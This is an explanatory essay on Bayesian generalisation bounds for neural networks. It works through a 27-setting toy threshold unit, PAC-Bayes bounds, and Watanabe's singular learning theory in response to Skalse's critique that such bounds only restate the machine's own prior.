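# Bayesian generalisation bounds and the prior implicit in a learning machine

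## Learning machines, priors and the question in dispute

Machine learning fits an adjustable mathematical function to examples, in the hope that the function will also give right answers on new cases. Success on new cases is called generalisation. A generalisation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on how often a fitted function will err on new cases. In a Bayesian generalisation bound, this limit depends on a prior, which is a weighting of the candidate functions fixed before any data arrive. The limit is low if the prior gives a lot of weight to functions that turn out to fit the data. If it gives them very little, the limit can be close to 100% error, which is too high to be useful even though the theorem still holds.

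The prior of a neural network is disputed because people who train networks do not normally write one down. Anyone applying a Bayesian bound to a network has to find the prior in the network's architecture, the training procedure, or their own assumptions.

### The parts of a learning machine

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameter space is the set of all possible settings of those numbers. The function space is the set of all functions from inputs to outputs that at least one setting computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. The network's architecture, meaning its layout of units and connections, fixes this map. A learning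 machine consists of the two spaces, the map and a rule for choosing a setting from data. For networks, that rule is usually some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a random setting and repeatedly nudges it in a direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples.

The map from parameters to functions matters because SGD changes the parameters, while the network's errors depend on the function it computes, and different parameter settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. Some functions correspond to many more parameter settings than others.

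Two kinds of error need separating. Training error is the share of training examples that a function gets wrong. Generalisation error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. The second number only has a meaning if something ties fresh examples to old ones, and the usual tie is independent sampling: every example, past or future, is a separate draw from one unknown distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one that the present dispute turns on. A classifier that learned from daylight photographs and now has to work at night falls outside it. (Some authors use "generalisation error" for the gap between the two errors. For a function that fits every training example the gap and the error are the same number, so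 the ambiguity does little harm below.)

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over parameter settings. It multiplies the weight of each setting by the likelihood, which is the probability that the setting gives to the labels in the training data, and then rescales so that the weights again add up to one. The result is the posterior. The total before rescaling is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior as a whole gives to the training labels. If the labels contain no noise, all this becomes very simple. A setting either fits every example (likelihood 1) or does not (likelihood 0). Write S for the training data and P(f) for the prior weight of a function f. Then:

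P(S) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f that fit S

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the settings that fit the training data, and the marginal likelihood P(S) is the share of prior mass on those settings. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe a procedure called "guess and check", which draws settings at random from the prior and keeps the first one that fits all the training data. That setting is exactly one draw from the posterior. Nobody could train a large network this way, since the expected number of guesses is 1/P(S), but the procedure is a good illustration of what a Bayesian learner is.

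### A machine with 27 settings

A toy example shows how a prior over parameters turns into a prior over functions. A single threshold unit has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The weights w1 and w2 and the offset b can each be -1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. A flat prior gives each setting probability 1/27.

There are 16 possible functions from two bits to one bit. Going through the 27 settings by hand gives this count:

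| Function | Settings that compute it | Share of prior |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 | 44.4% |
| always 1 | 4 | 14.8% |
| AND, OR, NOR, x1, x2, NOT x1, NOT x2, "x1 but not x2", "x2 but not x1", "x1 or not x2", "x2 or not x1" | 1 each | 3.7% each |
| XOR, XNOR, NAND | 0 | 0% |

(NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0, XOR when they differ, XNOR when they agree, and NAND unless both are 1.)

The right-hand column is the induced prior, the distribution over functions that results from drawing parameters at random and applying the parameter-function map. Although the prior over settings was uniform, the induced prior is very uneven. Most of the probability on "always 0" comes from the nine settings with b = -1. In those settings the sum can exceed 0 only if both weights and both inputs are 1, so one setting computes AND and the other eight compute "always 0".

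Suppose the training set contains the inputs (0,0) and (1,0), both with label 0. Fifteen of the 27 settings fit. Twelve of these give "always 0", and the other three give AND, x2 and "x2 but not x1". The marginal likelihood is therefore 15/27, or about 56%. The posterior puts 12/15, or 80%, on "always 0" and under 7% on each of the other three functions. All four functions fit the data, so the data cannot explain the preference for "always 0". That preference is an inductive bias, the general name for whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit.

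Whether this bias helps depends on the true function. If all four inputs are equally likely in future, a function drawn from the posterior errs on average about 7% of the time when the true function is "always 0" and about 43% of the time when it is x2. A learner that gave equal weight to the four fitting functions would err 25% of the time in either case.

The bias also depends on small details of the architecture. Changing "above 0" to "at or above 0" leaves the flat prior over settings unchanged but reverses the table. "Always 1" now has twelve settings and "always 0" has four, and the machine cannot produce XOR, XNOR or AND.

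Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish restriction biases, which exclude functions, from preference biases, which rank the functions that remain. The toy unit has both, and the three functions with no settings are the ones it excludes. Large networks exclude comparatively few functions, so nearly all the interest is in how they rank the rest. The toy unit's mechanism also operates in large networks. Buzaglo and colleagues study networks in which each weight takes one of a limited set of values, including zero. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one if the outgoing weights of its surplus units are zero. The incoming weights of those units can then take any value without affecting the output, so functions that a narrow network can compute have an enormous number of settings in a wide one.

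### The random-label experiment

For a long time, the standard theory of generalisation made little use of how a network ranks functions that fit the training data equally well. Classical statistical learning theory works with capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a function space can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability training error and generalisation error are close for every function in the space, whatever distribution the data come from. It therefore matters little which fitting function the learner picks.

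Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that position hard to defend for neural networks. They trained a version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They switched off the usual regularisers, which are methods meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero). The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again, changing nothing else. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

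Training on random labels took longer than training on the real ones by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with other architectures, and networks could still fit the training set when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted about 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Turning the regularisers back on improved test accuracy slightly on the real CIFAR-10 labels (the best Inception figure was 89.31%), but accuracy was good without them.

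The two CIFAR-10 runs are a problem for the classical account because they used the same machine, yet one network misclassified about 14% of new images and the other about 90%. An explanation based only on the function space, or only on properties of the training method that do not depend on the labels, implies the same conclusion about both.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the effective capacity is not small even if we count only the functions SGD can reach. If SGD could reach only a small part of the function space, the network should have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them. They also note that the experiment does not refute the classical theorems, which cover the worst case over all distributions. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee of that kind, but a learner can do well without the guarantee if its biases happen to suit the data.

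A marginal likelihood depends on the labels as well as the machine, so a Bayesian bound built on it can in principle be tight for real labels and loose for random ones, as the experiment requires. In the toy unit, the labels 0 and 0 on the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) had a marginal likelihood of 15/27. If the label of (0,0) is changed to 1, only three settings fit and the marginal likelihood drops to 3/27, although the machine and its prior are the same.

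### The charge, and three questions

Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are such models, and by 2023 some people in AI safety hoped that SLT would explain why they generalise. In November of that year, Joar Skalse (2023), who had earlier worked on generalisation in neural networks, objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He called the theory's generalisation bound "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", arguing that it guarantees good results only relative to the prior implicit in the learning machine.

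The phrase combines several independent complaints. The first is about what the bounds assert. A theorem about the average over problems drawn from the prior is much weaker than a theorem about whichever problem we actually face, but both are called "Bayesian". The second is about whose prior it is. Skalse's wording places it inside the machine, but a prior could also come from the training method, or from an analyst who picks one in order to prove a theorem. The third is about whether the bounds describe real networks. SGD is not guess and check, and a theorem about draws from a posterior might have little to do with what SGD finds. The bounds might also be far above the measured errors.

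Valle Pérez and colleagues locate the prior in the architecture. They argue that the parameter-function map itself strongly favours simple functions, and that SGD does little more than sample from the parameter settings that fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) develops this view into a full Bayesian treatment of networks that learn functions of a few bits. The most recent related result is a theorem by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, about a learner that picks uniformly at random among the settings that fit. Skalse also shares the architectural view, and thinks it leaves nothing for SLT to explain on this problem.

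Others credit the training method. The working hypothesis of *Deep learning* (2021) is that training algorithms select among functions that fit the data equally well. A different approach treats the prior as the analyst's choice, since the PAC-Bayes theorems hold for any prior that does not depend on the training data. These theorems give generalisation bounds that loosen as the learner moves away from its prior. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses such bounds to argue that existing theory readily explains generalisation in large networks.

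Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, replied under Skalse's post that the theory comes close to explaining how a machine with surplus parameters can generalise, but does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do. Many of these accounts infer good generalisation from the simplicity of a function. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of this step because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation.

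## What Bayesian generalisation bounds promise

Some theorems about Bayesian learners are open to Skalse's objection because they guarantee good results only for problems drawn from the machine's own prior. Others hold for each true function separately, and the prior affects only how strong the guarantee is for that function. The two kinds differ in what they average over, what they assume about the true function, and how they use the prior.

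### Averaging over the prior

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, consider a learner that knows the prior distribution P from which the true function is drawn. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. Their Bayes algorithm keeps every function that fits the labels so far and predicts the label given by the functions with the greater total prior probability. No other strategy has a lower probability of error on the next label.

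The proof is short. If the true function is drawn from P, then after some labels have been seen, the probability that the next label is 1 equals p, the posterior probability of the functions that output 1 on the next input. Predicting the more likely label is wrong with probability min(p, 1 - p), and no other prediction has a lower chance of error. The argument works for any fixed sequence of inputs, so the inputs need not be random.

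All the force of the theorem lies in the first "if", as the 27-setting unit shows. Suppose the unit has seen one example, the input (0,0) with label 0. Eighteen settings fit: the twelve for "always 0", and one each for AND, OR, x1, x2, "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1". Three of the eighteen output 1 on (1,0), three do so on (0,1), and four do so on (1,1). The Bayes algorithm therefore predicts 0 on all three unseen inputs. How often that is wrong depends on where the truth comes from:

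| Source of the truth, given that (0,0) has label 0 | Error on the three unseen inputs |
|---|---|
| The unit's own prior | 10/54, about 19% |
| The prior of the variant unit that outputs 1 "at or above 0" | 33% |
| All 16 functions equally likely | 50% |
| The truth is OR | 100% |

The theorem covers only the top row, where it guarantees that no learner can do better than 19% on problems that the unit's own prior generates. In the third row no learner can do better than 50%, but in the last row a learner with a different prior could have done much better.

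Haussler and colleagues also analyse the Gibbs algorithm, which is the same as guess and check. It uses one typical fitting function instead of the full Bayesian average. If the truth comes from the prior, this makes its probability of error higher than the Bayes algorithm's, but at most twice as high. On the unit, the Gibbs algorithm's probability of error is about 30%, against 19% for the Bayes algorithm.

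They averaged over a prior because the standard capacity bounds were too pessimistic. Those bounds allow for the worst true function, the worst distribution of inputs and the worst learner among all that fit the data. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the machine can label in every possible way. If inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the true function is drawn from the prior, the Bayes algorithm's error on the m-th example is at most d/m, whatever the prior is. The unit has d = 3, so the bound for its second example is 150%, which is uninformative. The actual error is 19% because the prior is uneven, and d does not depend on the prior.

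### How much loss the average case allows

Much of the theory uses log loss because counting errors ignores how confident a prediction was. A learner that gave probability p to the observed label has a loss of -log2 p bits. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, show that Bayesian averaging is also optimal for expected log loss when the truth comes from the prior, and they work out how large the optimal loss is. Their yardstick is a predictor that already knows the true function. The learner's excess log loss is whatever it loses beyond that predictor. Averaged over truths from the prior and over T predictions:

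expected excess log loss per prediction = I / T

Here I is the mutual information between the truth and the data, which is the number of bits the data reveal about the truth. The learner incurs one bit of loss, only once, for each bit it acquires. If the truth is one of a countable set of functions, the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the prior (the average of -log2 P(f)), so if that entropy is finite, the loss per prediction shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

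For the unit, the labels of all four inputs identify the function, so the expected total loss over those inputs equals the entropy of the induced prior, which is 2.87 bits, or 0.72 per input. If all 16 functions were equally likely, the loss would be 4 bits, the same as tossing a coin for each label. Haussler and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes is at most half the information gained, which is 1.43 here. The actual expected number is 26/27 when the inputs are taken in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1).

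Real networks have continuous parameters, and specifying a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits, but the learner needs only approximate values. Jeon and Van Roy define R(ε) as the number of bits about the truth that are enough to predict within ε of perfectly on average. The optimal loss per prediction is then at most R(ε)/T + ε, for any choice of ε. The first term is a fixed number of bits for describing the truth, spread over the data, and the second is a tolerance. Bounds of this form appear again below under much weaker assumptions.

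For neural networks, the theory assumes that a random network produced the data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with independent random weights is roughly linear in the parameter count. Earlier capacity bounds scaled with the product of parameter count and depth. If the weights follow a different distribution, the number of examples is roughly linear in depth and does not depend on width.

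*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) analyses a case where the truth is more complicated than the learner's model. The data come from an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and the learner does exact Bayesian inference over networks of finite width n. The error bound is the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of examples and grows only logarithmically with n. The second is about 3K/n, where K reflects how widely the true network's weight is spread over its hidden units, and more data does not reduce it. If compute is measured as parameters times examples, the bound is minimised by increasing both in proportion to each other as compute grows, up to logarithmic factors. Hoffmann and colleagues had already found evidence for the same rule in large training runs. The agreement is encouraging, but the theoretical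 result comes from minimising an upper bound and assumes that a neural network generated the data.

What happens if the learner has the wrong prior? Haussler and colleagues call this a common criticism of any Bayesian setting, and they have a partial answer. Let the truth come from a distribution Q while the learner uses P. The expected number of mistakes by the Bayes algorithm is then at most

(entropy of Q) + KL(Q‖P)

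in bits, with both terms calculated on the labels of the inputs seen so far. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of log2(Q/P). It is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as P gives less weight to functions that are common under Q. For the Gibbs algorithm, the sum shrinks by a factor of ln 2, about 0.69.

The penalty can be far too high. The variant unit in the table above gives 1/27 of its prior to NAND, which the original unit cannot compute. If the original unit learns truths drawn from the variant's prior, the penalty becomes infinite once all four inputs have appeared, even though no learner can make more than four mistakes on four inputs. The formula also gives a guarantee for a single fixed truth, not just for the average case. If Q puts all its weight on one function, its entropy is zero and the penalty is at most -log2 of the prior mass that the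 learner gives to that function.

### A bound for each truth

This guarantee needs only one prior. It compares a Bayesian learner with prior P to any single function f* that the machine can compute. The functions may output probabilities instead of definite labels.

1. The learner's losses on successive labels add up to -log2 of the probability that it gave to the whole sequence of labels. This is because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones.
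2. The probability of the whole sequence is a sum over all functions f. Each term is P(f) times the probability that f gives to the labels. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for f*.
3. Taking -log2 of both sides gives

total log loss of the learner ≤ -log2 P(f*) + total log loss of f*

If f* is the truth, the learner's total excess log loss is at most -log2 P(f*), however long the sequence. This bound holds for every f*, every sequence of inputs and every sequence of labels, and it does not assume that f* was drawn from P.

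On the unit, the bound is log2(27/12) = 1.17 bits if the truth is "always 0" and log2 27 = 4.75 bits if the truth is OR. XOR has zero prior mass, so it has no bound. For OR, the losses on the four labels add up to 4.75 bits. The learner gives probability 18/27 to the label 0 on (0,0) and loses 0.58 bits. It then gives probability 3/18 to the label 1 on (1,0) and loses 2.58 bits. Three settings remain, for OR, x1 and "x1 but not x2", so the learner gives probability 1/3 to the label 1 on (0,1) and loses another 1.58 bits. Only OR is then left, so the loss on (1,1) is zero. If the truth is XOR, the first three labels are the same as for OR, so the learner gives probability 1 to the label 1 on (1,1). The true label is 0, so the loss is infinite.

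The 4.75 bits for OR are consistent with the 100% error in the table above because they measure different things. The table describes a learner that has seen one example and then gets no more feedback. The bound covers the total loss in bits over a sequence in which the learner sees each label after predicting it. Every mistake adds at least 1 bit to this loss, because the learner must have given the correct label a probability of one half or less. So the unit can make at most four mistakes on OR, even over a million inputs, and at most one on "always 0".

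A prior's masses add up to 1, so giving more mass to one function leaves less for the others. Giving equal mass to each of the 13 functions that the unit can compute would make the total log2 13 = 3.70 bits for each. That is lower than the 4.75 bits for OR but much higher than the 1.17 bits for "always 0". No other prior gives a lower worst-case total over those 13 functions. Jeon and Van Roy present the general result that the lowest achievable worst-case loss equals the information gained under the least favourable prior. Even a worst-case analysis therefore involves a prior, the one that makes learning hardest.

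The best-known relative of the bound comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning in which the hypotheses are computer programs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, adapts it to predicting labels from inputs. He treats all bit strings of a fixed length as programs for a chosen universal computer and weights them equally. If a program's instructions need only k bits, the remaining bits can take any value without affecting what it does, so about 2^-k of all the strings carry out the same computation. A flat prior over strings therefore gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. The same mechanism gave "always 0" twelve of the 27 settings. With this prior, the learner's total excess log loss is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that produced the labels, which is that process's Kolmogorov complexity.

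Full Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so Bushnaq also limits the programs to a fixed amount of time and memory. The true process may exceed these limits, so the comparison function f* is any program within them that predicts the labels fairly well. The learner does as well as this program to within the program's length in bits. Switching to another universal computer adds the length of a translator to this margin, if the new computer has somewhat more time and memory.

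These results come close to a theorem connecting a function's simplicity to good generalisation, which Sterkenburg and colleagues said they did not know of, but they fall short of it. They show that a learner with a particular prior predicts well if the truth is simple, or if some simple program predicts well. They do not guarantee that the truth is simple when a learner finds a simple function that fits its data.

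### From prior mass to parameter volume

The bound as it stands is no use for a network with real-valued parameters, because any single setting has a prior mass of zero. Bushnaq's remedy is to count a whole region of settings. Let the prior be uniform over a box in parameter space, and let w* be any setting in the box that predicts the labels well. Choose a tolerance ε. The region around w* consists of every setting w whose outputs satisfy

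|log2 f(y|x,w) - log2 f(y|x,w*)| ≤ ε for every possible input x and both labels y

Here f(y|x,w) is the probability that the network with setting w assigns to label y on input x, and v is the fraction of the box's volume that this region takes up.

The derivation repeats the three steps above with an integral in place of the sum. The probability that the learner gives to a sequence of N labels is an average over the whole box. Discarding everything outside the region can only lower it. Inside the region, each setting's probability for each label is at least 2^-ε times that of w*, so over N labels it is at least 2^(-Nε) times as large. Taking -log2 gives

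total log loss of the learner ≤ -log2 v + Nε + total log loss of w*

Bushnaq states the result for expected loss when the labels come from a probabilistic process, but the inequality holds for each sequence of labels. Suppose v is 2^-1000 and there are 10,000 labels. The first term is 1,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per label, and a tolerance of 0.01 adds 0.01 bits per label. The learner is therefore at most 0.11 bits per label worse than w*, even though w* and its close equivalents fill only a tiny part of the box.

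Reducing the tolerance ε lowers the second term, but it also shrinks the region, which raises the first. If all D parameters affect the outputs independently, halving ε halves the region's extent in every direction, which adds about D bits. For a network with a million such parameters, that is about a million bits, far more than 10,000 labels could offset. Halving ε adds no bits for directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function, so the bound can be good for a very large network if many of its settings compute nearly the same function.

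SLT uses a closely related volume, but counts a setting as close if its excess log loss is small on average over the training distribution. An average is enough because SLT assumes independent sampling from that distribution. Bushnaq's derivation needs no assumption about where inputs come from, because the settings in the region agree with w* on every possible input. The inputs could follow a pattern, be picked by an adversary, or change from daylight photographs to night-time ones halfway through.

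This generality makes the region smaller. A setting that matches w* on every realistic photograph but differs on some pattern of static falls outside it. Bushnaq notes that we can enlarge the region by leaving out inputs we are sure will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. At the end of the post, he guesses that his -log2 v will tend to be smaller than its SLT counterpart. By his own definitions it should be larger. If w* computes the truth, any setting within ε on all inputs is also within ε on average, so his region lies inside the SLT one. The post leaves open how large -log2 v is for real networks.

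The bound's guarantee under distribution shift is also easy to overstate. The bound limits the total loss over the whole sequence, but all of that loss may come after the shift. Suppose that the unit's true function is OR and that the first million inputs are all (0,0). The unit loses 0.58 bits on the first of them and nothing on the rest. When (1,0) finally appears, the unit gives the correct label a probability of 3/18, the same as after a single example. The bound still holds, because the unit then sees the correct label and updates. If it stopped updating before the shift, it would lose 2.58 bits every time (1,0) appeared, with no limit on the total. Many networks in use have fixed parameters, so the guarantee under shift is weaker for them than it sounds.

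This problem largely goes away when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Haussler and colleagues prove that, if the truth is drawn from the prior, the expected information from each new label never increases as examples accumulate. The expected loss on the next example is then at most the average loss so far, so a bound on the total loss also gives a bound on the expected loss on the next example.

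The other restriction is that the derivation covers only Bayesian learners. The first step needs predictions averaged over the whole posterior, since only then do the losses add up to -log2 of a single sum. SGD returns one parameter setting, and the proof doesn't rule out that it lies in a tiny, atypical part of the set of settings that fit. The averaged prediction also doesn't have to match that of any single network. Haussler and colleagues point out that the Bayes algorithm may predict with a rule outside the function space.

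### PAC-Bayes: a bound for most training samples

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound holds with probability at least 1 - δ over the random draw of training examples, where δ allows for an unlucky sample and the truth stays fixed. PAC-Bayes bounds add a prior P over functions and a second distribution Q, from which the trained learner draws a function for each prediction. Q may be the Bayesian posterior, but it can also be the distribution produced by adding random noise to a trained network's parameters.

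Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, trace the approach to David McAllester and Olivier Catoni, and give a current form of the theorem. With probability at least 1 - δ over m independent training examples:

generalisation error of Q ≤ training error of Q + 2 √[ (2 KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m - 1) ]

The errors are averages over functions drawn from Q, and KL is now in natural logarithms.

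Valle Pérez and colleagues use a sharper form due to Langford and Seeger. Write e for the training error of Q and E for its generalisation error. Then, again with probability at least 1 - δ:

e ln(e/E) + (1 - e) ln((1 - e)/(1 - E)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m - 1)

The bound holds for any data distribution and for all Q at once, so the learner can pick Q after seeing the data. The only condition on the prior P is that it must not depend on the training sample.

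It is easiest to see why any such prior will do when there is no noise. A function whose true error is E fits all m examples with probability (1 - E)^m, so the prior mass on functions that have error E or more and still fit the data is at most (1 - E)^m on average over samples. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 - δ this mass is at most (1 - E)^m / δ. With 10,000 examples, an error of 8% and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 2^-1196. If all the functions that fit the data have a combined prior mass of 2^-1000, then those with an error of 8% or more make up at most about 2^-196 of the posterior, and nearly every draw from it has an error below 8%.

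At no point does this argument treat the prior as a claim about which truths are likely. P is just a fixed set of weights for adding up the chances that bad functions get lucky. It has to be fixed in advance because otherwise an analyst could put all the weight on a function that memorises this particular sample and errs everywhere else. The chance of (1 - E)^m would then no longer apply, as the analyst picked the function for its fit. (A full proof lets the threshold of 8% depend on the data as well, for which it needs an extra term that grows like ln m.)

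When Q is the Bayesian posterior and there is no noise, the divergence KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the marginal likelihood. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtain:

-ln(1 - E) ≤ [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m - 1)

E is the average error over draws from the posterior. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) use a similar argument to derive a bound that holds with high probability instead of on average. They also prove that their bound is optimal up to a constant factor for very large training sets, if the error falls as a power of the number of examples. Both bounds apply rigorously to draws from the posterior, but to apply the earlier bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the parameter settings that fit the training data nearly uniformly.

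Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and δ = 0.01. If P(S) is 2^-1000, the right-hand side is (693.1 + 14.5)/9,999, or 0.0708, and the marginal-likelihood form bounds the error at 6.8%. If P(S) is 2^-5000, the bound is 29%. The looser square-root form in Yi and colleagues gives 75% when P(S) is 2^-1000. Some of that gap comes from loose constants and the rest from the square root, which makes the bound fall more slowly as data accumulate.

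Random labels show how the bound adapts to the data. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 inputs, and the marginal likelihoods of these labellings add up to 1, so their average is 2^-10,000. At that value the bound is just over 50%, the error rate of coin-tossing. The bound is therefore useless for random labels, as it must be to be consistent with the experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

The marginal likelihood P(S) also links PAC-Bayes to the bound for each truth. By the first step of the proof in that section, -log2 P(S) is the total log loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts the training labels in sequence. This loss cannot exceed -log2 P(f*) for a true function f*, because f* is among the functions that fit. PAC-Bayes therefore uses the learner's log loss on past labels to bound its future errors. Unlike the prior mass on the truth, this loss can be calculated without knowing the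 true function, although the calculation is hard for a large network. However, the theorem requires independent examples from one distribution, which the bound for each truth did not.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) credits Germain and colleagues with showing a more general link, that whenever the likelihood is bounded, some PAC-Bayes bounds improve steadily as the marginal likelihood rises. It also cautions that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection with the marginal likelihood. A higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger guarantee, but the network that has it will not necessarily make fewer errors than its rival.

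For the 27-setting unit, suppose 100 independent examples include all four inputs and δ = 0.05. The posterior's error bound is 8.8% if the truth is "always 0" and 11.0% if it is OR. The true error is zero in both cases, so neither bound is tight, and most of each comes from the term ln(2m/δ), which does not depend on the prior. The bound for each truth failed completely on XOR. No setting computes XOR, but OR agrees with it on three of the four inputs. If Q puts all its weight on OR and 25 of the 100 examples have the input (1,1), the training error is 25%, and the Langford-Seeger form gives a bound of about 49%. This bound is weak but finite, because an error counts as one error here no matter how confident the prediction was.

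Without added noise, a trained network is a single point in parameter space, and the divergence of a single point from a continuous prior is infinite. The bounds therefore apply to a noisy version of the network. Yi and colleagues describe the usual way to extend them to the network without noise. If, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on all permitted inputs, a slightly looser bound holds for the noiseless network. The training error in this bound also counts examples where the correct class leads by γ or less. As in Bushnaq's derivation, the argument uses a neighbourhood of similar settings because a single setting has no prior mass.

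### What the prior does in each guarantee

"Good relative to its own prior" describes the average-case theorem exactly. That theorem assumes that truths are drawn from the prior, so it does not apply if the real problem comes from elsewhere. The bound for each truth and the PAC-Bayes bound do not need this assumption. Both still hold when the prior is badly chosen, but they become larger and can become useless. The prior determines how large the bound is for each function. Whether it is small for the functions that matter in practice is a separate question about the machine and the world.

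| | Average-case theorem | Bound for each truth | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over | True functions, weighted by the prior | No truths; at most the noise in the labels | The learner's random draws, for most training samples |
| Assumes about the truth | It comes from the prior | Nothing, but the bound is useful only if a function with enough prior mass predicts well | Nothing, but the bound is useful only if functions with enough prior mass fit the data |
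| Assumes about the inputs | Nothing | Nothing | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Role of the prior | Determines which truths occur | Sets the cost of each truth | Sets the cost of each distribution that the learner may end with |
| Learner covered | Bayesian | Bayesian, with feedback after every prediction | Any learner described by a distribution over functions |
| Result on the 27-setting unit | 19% error on unseen inputs after one example, (0,0) with label 0 | 1.17 bits for "always 0", 4.75 for OR, no bound for XOR | After 100 examples, 8.8% for "always 0", 11.0% for OR, about 49% for XOR |

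## The charge that the bound only restates the machine's own prior

Skalse directed his objection at a set of theorems by Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learners with redundant parameters. As in Bushnaq's derivation, their guarantee depends on how much of the prior lies close to the truth. Watanabe worked out how this quantity shrinks as the definition of "close" becomes stricter, and how that affects a learner's error as data accumulate.

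### Watanabe's results

Most textbook statistics concerns regular models. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet says one condition for regularity is that the map from parameters to models is injective, so two different parameter settings never give the same predictions. A regular model's predictions must also change, to first order, with every small change in its parameters. Neural networks break both conditions, so they are singular.

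Suppose the examples are independent draws from a true distribution q. For a parameter setting w, let K(w) be its expected excess log loss per example. Logarithms are natural from here on, so losses are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Let V(ε) be the prior mass on settings with K(w) below a tolerance ε. Watanabe proves that, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (-log ε)^(m-1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Each halving of the tolerance ε divides the volume by roughly 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to pick out a nearly correct setting. The multiplicity m is a whole number that contributes a slower, logarithmic factor, with a higher m giving more volume. The constant c does not depend on ε.

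With one or two parameters, each uniform between -1 and 1, direct calculation gives λ and m:

| Excess loss K | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| w1² + w2² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.00008% |
| w1² · w2² | ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79% |
| w1⁶ | ε^(1/6) | 1/6 | 1 | 10% |

The first two rows are regular models. A regular model with D parameters has λ = D/2, so λ is like half a parameter count, except that redundancy lowers it. In the third row, the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. The fourth row has only one perfect setting, but the loss rises so slowly around it that a tenth of the prior lies within the tolerance.

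Watanabe's second result concerns the free energy F_n, which is another name for -log of the marginal likelihood of n examples:

F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ log n - (m - 1) log log n

Here w* is the best setting and L_n(w*) is its average log loss on the training examples. The approximation leaves out terms that stay about the same size as n grows. The λ log n term comes from the trade-off in Bushnaq's bound, where a tolerance of ε adds nε in extra loss plus -log of the volume within that tolerance. If we replace his volume with V(ε), the best tolerance is λ/n, and the two parts add up to λ log n plus smaller terms. That argument gives only an upper limit, but Watanabe shows that the learner's loss does include a term of this size.

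The same formula can be applied to separate regions of parameter space to find which one holds most of the posterior. Suppose region A predicts worse than region B by 0.01 nats per example, but its λ is lower by 20. A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 20 log n, which holds up to about 19,800 examples. Beyond that, B has the lower free energy and holds most of the posterior. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

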